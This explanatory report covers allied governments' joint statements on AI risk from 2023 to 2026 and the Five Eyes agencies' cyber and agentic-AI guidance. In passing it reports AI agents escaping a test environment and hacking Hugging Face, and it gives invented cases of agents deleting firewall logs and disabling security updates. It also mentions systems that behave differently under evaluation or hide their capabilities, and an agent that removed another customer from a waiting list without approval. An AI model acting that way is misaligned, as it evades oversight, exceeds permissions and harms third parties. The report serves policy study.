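# Joint statements on AI risk by allied governments: what they commit to, how they are drafted and what they change

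## What is a joint statement on AI risk, and who issues one?

A joint statement on AI risk is a text in which several governments, or their agencies, publish a shared position on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some are called declarations or calls, but the name does not affect their legal force. Governments have issued them since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Most statements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time.

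One example is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The text is about a page long and has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask AI companies to test their models before release, governments to coordinate standards, and members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution. No parliament voted on it, and no court can enforce it. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), governments would still have to negotiate the practical details, including the level of capability that would trigger intervention.

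### Three kinds of statement

Joint statements differ in who signs them and whom they address. In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies, two of them American, wrote to the leaders of organisations. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), tells boards and executives to tighten ordinary defences before AI speeds up attacks any further. It is a warning that commits the governments to nothing and does not address other states.

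When leaders or ministers issue a declaration, they speak mainly to one another and to the public. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments set an agenda for themselves. According to the text reprinted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), they will identify risks of shared concern and build policies on those risks in their own countries, but they only "encourage" others to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. Voters also learn from a signature where a leader stands. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support for the Call for Control in a Facebook post the day after its launch. The Call fits this type of statement a little less well, since the leaders addressed their first demand to companies, none of which signed.

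Companies sign some joint statements alongside governments. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, governments and firms signed separate documents. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) described pledges from both, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists only 27 countries and the European Union as signatories to the ministers' statement. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a single text in Paris. Some of its commitments apply to policy makers, some to developers and some to both. Companies that sign such a text make promises of their own instead of receiving other people's demands. However, every company must be able to accept the wording, a constraint that leaders writing by themselves do not face.

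This text has three titles: the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). "Paris Call" is the most convenient, but it can be confused with the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace and with the statement that closed the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

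A joint statement can come from just two governments. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026, in a text published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). British and Norwegian ministers issued the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* after a meeting on 12 November. Both texts resemble work plans. For instance, the British and Canadian governments intend to set up regular exchanges on model capabilities and look into swapping staff.

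Many diplomatic agreements about AI are not joint statements on AI risk. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technologies and infrastructure needed to build advanced AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Its signatories worry about depending too heavily on particular suppliers. Joint statements on AI risk instead address what a finished model might do, or help someone to do.

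### What "allied" means

Only some of the groups that issue these statements are standing groups of allies. The Five Eyes and the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have fixed memberships, so the expected signatories are known before drafting begins, and a missing one would be newsworthy.

The two calls of autumn 2026 brought together signatories that agreed with them, whether or not they were military allies. Denmark, Estonia, Germany and Türkiye, which all signed the Call for Control, belong to NATO. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed it but have no military alliance with any of those four. "Ally" still has a looser political use. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes the former British cabinet minister Darren Jones, who called the signatories the country's "natural allies" when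 he urged his government to join. He is very unlikely to have meant a defence treaty. Diplomats often prefer "like-minded", the term that the British and Canadian governments use for a group of ministers whom Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened three days before the launch.

The signatories also do not form a bloc. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control in September and the San Francisco Declaration in November. Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call, which the United States did not sign, and six days later joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. For most of these texts, "allied governments" therefore means little more than governments that could agree on the text in question.

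An even wider group of governments had met at Bletchley. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, sat on stage beside Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* also reported that some delegates disliked China's presence. All 28 governments in attendance signed, according to Computer Weekly, and a news report carried by cur.at states that China was one of them.

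| Date | Text | Issuer | Governments | Companies signed? | United States and China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the AI Safety Summit | 28 and the EU | No | Both signed | Computer Weekly; cur.at |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit | 27 and the EU | No (separate pledges) | United States only | UK government |
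| 22 June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | Heads of six security agencies | 5 | No | United States only | Five Eyes cyber security agencies |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | Leaders and foreign ministers, launched by Finland and Norway | 20 and the European Commission | No | Neither | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Heads of state and government with company chiefs, led by France | 9 | Yes, 9 | Neither | Government of the Netherlands |

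The summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 also produced statements, but these covered more than frontier risk. Signatory counts for both autumn texts depend on the date of the count, because governments can add their names after publication. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) already gave a count of 21 countries a day after the launch of the Call for Control. For the Paris Call, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch version has nine of each. Some press reports count leaders instead of countries, and two of those leaders are from Finland.

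### The risks that the signatories name

Misuse means that a person uses a capable model to do harm they could not otherwise do, or could do only slowly. Governments most often raise cyber security and CBRN, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. In cyber security, the Five Eyes agencies argue that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which leaves defenders less time to patch it. On weapons, ministers at Seoul agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" matters because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. The Paris signatories refer to all four CBRN categories.

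Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user. In 2023 governments described this possibility in guarded terms; the UK government's press release on the Bletchley Declaration referred to "unintended issues of control". Three years later, the Paris signatories attribute the danger to growing autonomy and to misalignment, a mismatch between a model's goals and its developers' intentions.

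Several incidents occurred between those two texts. The Call for Control says that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The Straits Times reported that passage alongside the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. Researchers disagree about what such cases prove. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported in October that around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted an international body to oversee containment standards. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' call and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential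 risk. A government can sign the Call for Control without taking a side, because an agent that breaks into someone else's computers is a problem under either view.

Incidents also cross borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, and the damage may occur in a country whose government has no authority over the developer and learns of the fault late. Wong said he signed because risks that cross borders require international cooperation on safeguards. This is also why the Paris signatories want governments and companies to classify incidents in the same way and to share early signs of serious harm before it occurs.

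### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models to check developers' accounts of them, and studies the risks of advanced AI more generally. Its staff may give a model standard tasks in a dangerous field, or deliberately try to make it misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

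Joint statements have helped to connect these bodies. At Seoul, leaders attached a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science to their declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The UK government said at the time that the institutes would share what they knew about models' capabilities, limits and risks, and would monitor harms and safety incidents. The practical aim is to make results comparable, because two institutes that test the same model with different methods may be unable to use their results to check each other's. The Paris signatories hope that an existing international network for AI measurement will reduce that problem.

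An institute need not have a regulator's powers. When Jones made his appeal in September 2026, testing before release was voluntary in Britain and the United States, and the British institute relied on special access to American models. The US government can block that access. CNA reported that the Trump administration did not lift a block on American laboratories giving the institute early access for safety testing until October. Jones thought this dependence partly explained why his government would want to stay aligned with the United States.

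### What governments hope to gain

A joint statement first sets out a shared view of the risks. The UK government's main objectives for the Bletchley summit included agreement on the risks and opportunities of AI, and on a process for further cooperation. Such agreement is useful even when governments promise nothing, because an official who wants money for model testing can point to a danger that 28 governments have already acknowledged, rather than having to prove that it exists.

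Governments also want industry to notice joint statements. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, grants that the Paris Call signals the Canadian government's approach, but he doubts that the signal will do much. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* he says that he has nothing against the content, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". His objection is stronger against companies' promises than against a text meant to get governments talking.

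The longer-term aim is to hold further talks, and the texts do build on one another towards that. The Paris signatories cite the companies' commitments from Seoul and the Call for Control as groundwork, and the British and Canadian governments present their renewed partnership as a next step after the Five Eyes warning and the Call. The most ambitious plan came on 30 November 2026 from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Britain presides over the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails as a starting point: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology away from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for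 discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will need the agreement of the United States and China, G20 members that were both absent from the two calls of autumn 2026. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

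## What do security agencies say when they warn together about AI?

When security agencies warn together about AI, they mostly tell organisations how to defend themselves. The best-known case is the three-page Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026. Its claim that change would come within months made headlines in several countries, but most of the rest is advice that security staff already knew.

### Who issued the June 2026 warning

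News outlets disagreed about who issued the warning. NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* and NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* wrongly attributed it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, none of whose members signed it. The Council's members are mostly watchdogs that supervise spy agencies, such as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, according to the list published by IGIS, Australia's inspector-general of intelligence and security.

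The six signatories run national cyber defence. Four lead the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The other two are the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the head of cyber security at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The American copy, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), has the same names. All the bodies except CISA, a civilian agency, belong to signals intelligence agencies, so reports that call them "intelligence agencies" are nearly right. The signatories may well see secret reporting on hackers, but their job is to persuade organisations to protect their networks, which gives them a reason to sound urgent.

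### From the forecast to the advice

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies begin by warning that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both attack and defence. They add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They do not explain who anticipates this, which expectations they mean, how many months they have in mind, or what capability would prove them right. Near the end, they warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. This claim is easier to defend, and a board that last reviewed its defences two years ago can act on it without knowing what the next model will do.

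The agencies then argue that AI makes attackers faster. Once a software flaw is published, attackers try to work out how to exploit it before organisations install the fix. Suppose AI cuts the attackers' work from three weeks to a day. An organisation that installs fixes once a month then stays open to attack for most of that month. The agencies give no figures of this kind. They also expect more zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Fast patching does not help against these, which is partly why the agencies tell readers that breaches will occur and that no single product will protect them.

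The agencies want boards and executives to treat cyber risk as their own business risk instead of leaving it to technical staff, and to give their security chiefs authority and money. The agencies also say leaders must be confident that their controls will work during a real incident, not just that they exist. Many companies would struggle to meet that standard. Leaders are also asked to reconsider "long-standing trade-offs". The agencies give no examples, but a common one is keeping an old control system running in a factory because replacing it would stop production.

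The agencies then recommend five practical actions. Organisations should reduce their attack surface by disconnecting systems that don't need to be online and isolating those that cannot safely stay online. They should install security updates faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles. They should address unsupported software, which no longer receives fixes and which the agencies call a "strategic liability". They should give fewer people access to critical systems, require strong authentication and regularly review who can do what. Finally, they should assume a breach will happen and rehearse their response. The agencies admit that none of this advice is new, but argue that AI has made it urgent.

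Finally, the agencies advise organisations to use AI in defence. They expect AI tools to help organisations find vulnerabilities earlier, write better software, notice unusual behaviour on a network and respond faster. They argue that defenders must use AI because adversaries already do. They name no products and do not discuss the damage such a tool might do if it goes wrong, although the same six agencies had written about that at length seven weeks earlier.

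### What the governments promise

The agencies assign every action in the statement to its readers and none to their governments. They often write "we must act" but never commit to a task of their own, such as providing new funding, offering a service for small firms or reporting back by a set date. They call their partnership deep and transparent, which describes the present rather than committing them to future action. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* points out that the text also has no fixed deadline and no regulatory mechanism.

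Individual agencies gave more detail on their own websites than in the joint text. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), which New Zealand's NCSC published alongside the joint text, says that the centre has access to frontier models and is working with their providers to understand the risks. The centre's work programme also includes more guidance for business and government, and help for the agencies carrying out the government's digital plans. These undertakings are modest, but New Zealanders could check in a year's time whether the centre had kept them, which they could not do with the joint text.

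The agencies cite no test, incident or model as evidence for their forecast, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that they do not specifically refer to classified sources either. They may have such sources but be unable to publish them, in which case the reader must trust the signatories' judgement, a weaker basis for spending money than a published result. Public evidence was available. CyberScoop observed that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months, and that openly available models had tended to run six to eight months behind those of the largest AI companies. A lag of that length could explain a forecast measured in months, but the agencies do not make this argument.

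### How the headlines rendered "months"

Many journalists reported the statement's claim about the pace of change as a warning that AI models capable of serious attacks would soon arrive. *Five Eyes warn of cyber threat ‘within months’* (Euronews, 2026) said models that could wreak havoc on governments and businesses were "mere months away". A CNN report carried by Scripps News said models were months away from launching attacks that could overwhelm defences. The Guardian's opening sentence, which the United States Studies Centre reproduces, referred to "devastating new cyber attacks". None of these descriptions is in the statement. Its strongest language about consequences refers to major operational and financial crises, which it says preparation can help to prevent.

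The statement signed by the five governments contains no forecast about public availability, although CyberScoop and The Next Web reported that the agencies expected dangerous models to be publicly available within months. The reported timeline may be a fair guess, given how quickly open models have caught up.

An AFP report, published as The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), stayed closer to the text. It opened by saying that models were improving fast enough to outsmart current security know-how within months, and it quoted the line about outdated assumptions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that houses Australia's cyber security centre, used the same line in its own summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), but left out the sentence about the timeline. This milder reading is probably the better guide to what the agencies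 wanted organisations to do. But the agencies also wrote the blunter sentence and placed it near the top, so reporters could reasonably use it.

### The American order against Anthropic's models

In April 2026, two months before the statement, the American company Anthropic said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. In June it released Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos 5 model, to the public. Days later, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

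The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company argues that the demonstration found only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CyberScoop also reported that older models and Chinese open-source ones could do the same work. The dispute illustrates a problem the Five Eyes agencies touch on only briefly, which is that a request to find and fix a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or from someone who plans to exploit the flaw.

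The Five Eyes statement appeared ten days after the order, while both models were still offline. Several outlets put the two events in one headline or paragraph. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the warning another sign of officials' growing concern about models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The statement names neither model, so the connection is the reporter's interpretation. NDTV added that the order had followed advice from American security agencies, but did not identify them. Nobody has shown that the NSA or CISA was behind both the order and the statement.

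There is some evidence that the warning had other origins. Unnamed officials quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped to explain its urgency. Axios gave the example of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose system switches between publicly available models and which claims to offer frontier capability without the risk of export controls. An American order can do little about such a product. Earlier Australian work also suggests that preparation began before the order. ASD's news page lists a publication on frontier models and cyber security on 8 May and another on using AI in cyber defence on 27 May, so the statement's two main themes were in print before the order existed. The order may still have affected when the agencies published or how strongly they worded the warning.

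The two American policies were in tension. On 22 June NSA and CISA leaders urged organisations to use AI in their defences, while another part of the government was keeping two of the most capable models from citizens of the four partner countries. The Commerce Department soon relented. On 27 June Fortune (2026) described a letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The company announced on 30 June that it was restoring global access to Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported the next day.

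### The technical guidance that came before

Agencies had been publishing more detailed advice together since 2023. Much of it is co-sealed guidance, where one national agency does most of the writing and several publish the result under their logos. Unlike the June statement, it is meant for people who build or run systems, and it is specific enough for them to check whether they have followed it.

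The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* came out in November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work with CISA. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists agencies from 18 countries, including Chile, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. The Guidelines cover four stages in the life of a system: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are aimed mainly at companies that provide AI systems, and CISA (2023) stressed that they apply to all AI systems, not only frontier models. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development* reports that the Guidelines call on providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

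By 2025 the agencies were turning their attention to organisations that use AI in their daily work. These are the main audience for NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, British and New Zealand centres. No Canadian agency co-wrote it. The agencies are concerned that an attacker who can alter the data a model learns from can alter its behaviour. They recommend ten practices, including recording where each dataset came from, digitally signing every revision and securely deleting data from old drives. For example, an organisation can check a file using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone has changed the file, the code no longer matches, and the organisation knows not to train on it.

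The agencies also put pressure on suppliers through their customers. They advise organisations to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of data known to be compromised, and to be cautious with any model that lacks such assurances. A large bank or a defence ministry could insist on a certificate, but a small firm that rents a model from one of a handful of providers probably could not.

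The agencies next addressed AI agents, which plan and take actions with little supervision. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document of 1 May 2026 as the first from the Five Eyes to deal specifically with agents. Australia appears to have led it, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* that it "joined" the Australian centre. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC and its partners, mainly advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems or sensitive data.

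The agencies explain why with invented cases. In one, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it permission to write to every part of the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, deleting the record that investigators would need. In another case, which involves no attacker, a company tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent turns off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation and that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities, problems that ordinary security testing was not designed to catch.

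| Date | Text | Agencies | Main audience | Main request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | 23, from 18 countries | Providers of AI systems | Build in security from design to maintenance | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | 6, from 4 countries | Organisations that use AI | Protect and trace data; seek assurances from suppliers | NSA |
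| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | 6, from 5 countries | Organisations that build or use agents | Keep agents to low-risk tasks with limited access | ASD’s ACSC |
| June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | 6, from 5 countries | Boards and executives | Take charge of cyber risk and speed up basic defences | Five Eyes cyber security agencies |

The same six agencies produced the last two texts, but their advice seems to conflict. The May text advised organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work, while the June text advised them to bring AI tools into security operations, which are among the most sensitive work an organisation does. The two can be reconciled, because a tool that flags suspicious traffic for a human analyst is not an agent that shuts down servers by itself. But the June text does not draw that distinction or mention the May guidance, and an executive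 who reads only this shorter document could easily miss the difference.

### Reception and follow-up

Olivia Shen, who directs the Strategic Technologies Program at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told CNN that the lesson of the warning was to prepare now, because breaches were bound to happen. She was most worried about small and medium-sized businesses that had spent too little on security, which she compared to "sitting ducks". The statement is weak here because it offers small firms no separate advice, even though a firm with twelve employees, unlike a large company, has no board to order a review and no staff to carry it out.

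Security companies also responded favourably. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, quoted Graeme Stewart of Check Point, who agreed with the agencies' assessment and wanted a global coalition on cyber defence. Andy Ward of Absolute Security warned that Britain risked "sleepwalking" into deeper vulnerabilities without AI-powered resilience. Both work for companies that sell security products, so their support is weak evidence of the statement's quality.

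Most of the complaints that the text was generic came from reporters. Reuters found it light on details and mostly a restatement of core advice, and CyberScoop wrote that the recommendations had hardly changed in decades. The agencies concede this, but whether it is a fault depends on what AI changes. If attackers still get in through unpatched software and weak passwords, only faster, the old advice is still right. An expert cited in Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) argued that organisations cannot patch their way out of the problem. The agencies partly answer this by telling readers to isolate systems and plan for breaches. They do not say how much faster organisations need to be, so a security chief who wants the budget to install fixes in two days instead of thirty has no figure from the statement to show the board.

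Politicians could also use the statement to support their own views. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, said it underscored what his committee had heard about China being months or even weeks from matching American frontier models, although the statement does not mention China. He wanted federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to be able to use advanced American models to find flaws first.

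Law firms passed the warning on to clients. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarised it as late as 14 July, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explained which kinds of model the agencies meant. This shows that the warning reached people who advise boards, but not that any board acted on it.

The clearest official follow-up came from Australia and built more on the May guidance than on the June statement. On 24 July ASD (2026) published advice on using agents in cyber defence, which partly resolves the tension between the two texts. It recommends logging what agents do and having a means to halt them. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that ASD also advises organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as they gain confidence in it. On 11 August ASD (2026) issued a notice about an incident in which an agent, without its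 user's explicit approval, removed another customer from a waiting list to get what the user had asked for. The agent could not undo the removal. ASD connected the case to the risk of unintended behaviour described in the May guidance and repeated the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

Australia was also revising the Essential Eight, its basic framework for cyber defence, but that consultation opened on 15 June, a week before the Five Eyes statement, so the statement did not prompt it. No agency or independent researcher appears to have published a measure of uptake, such as a survey of boards or a comparison of how quickly organisations installed fixes before and after June. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because the same executives were also reading about Mythos in the newspapers and may have acted on that instead.

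## What did governments promise in the declarations from 2023 to mid-2026?

From 2023 to mid-2026, governments promised very little about AI risk that anyone could later hold them to. They mostly agreed to study the dangers and keep meeting. The clearest exception came in May 2024, when ministers at Seoul planned to work out which levels of risk would be severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

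### Five questions for any commitment

Declarations are easy to overrate because diplomats write them in a confident tone. Five questions help to show how much a sentence commits anyone to do: who must act, how strong the operative verb is (the verb that states how far a signatory binds itself), what exactly the signatory would do, by when, and who will check.

The strength of a promise depends largely on its verb. Governments that "recognise" or "take note of" something only accept that it exists or matters. When they "encourage" or "call on" others, they are asking someone else to act. Governments that "strive to" or "aim to" do something promise effort rather than a result, while those that "plan to" do it state an intention that can change. The strongest verbs in these texts are "resolve to", "commit to" and "will". This ranking is rough, and a qualifier such as "as appropriate" can weaken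 any of them.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 governments and the European Union "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". "Resolve" is a strong verb, but a government could "support" a network by paying for fifty researchers or by sending one official to a workshop. The network would also include existing collaboration, so a country that already funded some safety research could claim to have complied on the day it signed. The governments set no date and asked nobody to check. If they had each promised to pay for ten researchers by the end of 2024, and had an outside body publish the numbers, a journalist could have found out in January 2025 who had kept the promise.

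### Bletchley and Hiroshima, 2023

The rest of the Bletchley Declaration describes the risks more clearly than it assigns tasks. The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They qualified even their agenda of studying the risks and making policy at home with the words "collaborating as appropriate". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short text. The governments gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but required nothing of them. The only date they gave was for their next meeting, which they hoped to hold in 2024 and did.

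On the second day of the summit, a smaller group discussed how to test models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, the group included leaders from ten countries and the European Union, and ten AI companies. They recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing. China, which had agreed to the main declaration, was not in this group.

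The G7 had published two far more detailed documents two days before the summit opened. Its leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and on 30 October announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, according to National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles and code conduct artificial intelligence*. The two documents overlap heavily. The first principle has the same wording as the first of the code's eleven actions, but the code adds instructions.

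Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should test a system at several points, particularly before release, and publish a report on every significant new release. They should also limit access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them. The governments listed risks for testers to consider, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

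The G7 governments were more specific about companies' work than about their own. Parts of the code even read as though companies had already agreed to it ("Organizations commit to..."), although governments wrote it and then invited organisations to endorse it. For themselves, the governments "commit to develop proposals" for tools that would help hold companies to the code. "Commit" is a strong verb, but it covers only proposals, and in the next sentence the governments say they "may explore to develop" monitoring mechanisms. They gave no date for the proposals. They also gave no date for updating the code and principles, which they will do "as necessary", according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*.

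The governments followed up on monitoring. In a declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) credited the Italian and Canadian presidencies with advancing a framework under which companies report on their practices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, supports the framework. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, called the original package a promising signal of international alignment. That description seems fair for the list of actions but is harder to apply to enforcement, because the governments wrote in the code that jurisdictions might implement it in their own ways.

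### Seoul, May 2024

Governments issued two main texts at Seoul, a day apart. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May at a session by video link. They represented the same governments as the safety-testing group at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes and similar bodies, and "strive to promote cooperation" between them on research. Supporting existing work need not require extra spending, but South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, used the same session to promote plans for a Korean institute, as Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported.

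The leaders also wrote that they "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing AI. This promise has the firmest verb in the declaration, but a few invitations to a conference would satisfy it. The statement on safety science attached to the declaration begins with weaker wording, in which the leaders "affirm the importance" of international coordination (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

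Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further on 22 May in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. One threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

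The ministers' plan answers four of the five questions, though not always firmly. The governments would act with companies, academics and civil society, which spreads the responsibility. They "plan to collaborate", which is a commitment of middling strength. The act is fairly definite, because people can tell whether thresholds have been written down. The date was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, although the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" by then. They named nobody to check whether the work was done. Even so, a reporter at the Paris summit could have asked to see the proposals, and the Bletchley text doesn't allow a similar check.

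The ministers also described loss of control more specifically than governments had at Bletchley, citing models that might get round safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without explicit human approval. They recognised that they had a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of dangerous models developed in their countries, and planned to share test data through their safety institutes "as appropriate".

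Yet the ministers used their strongest language outside the safety part. They wrote that they were "committed" to something four times, all in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, for example to helping small firms get access to AI resources and to promoting AI education. In the safety part they mostly recognise, affirm, acknowledge and encourage. The UK government's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), the notice that accompanied the text, promised "concrete steps" on safety, which describes the plan for thresholds but little else in the ministers' text.

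### New Delhi, February 2026

Some governments declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. India then hosted the fourth summit in the series. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the first in the Global South and reported both the declaration and a "$200 billion boost" for India.

The version of the declaration published for the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as supporters. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations, two more than that list.

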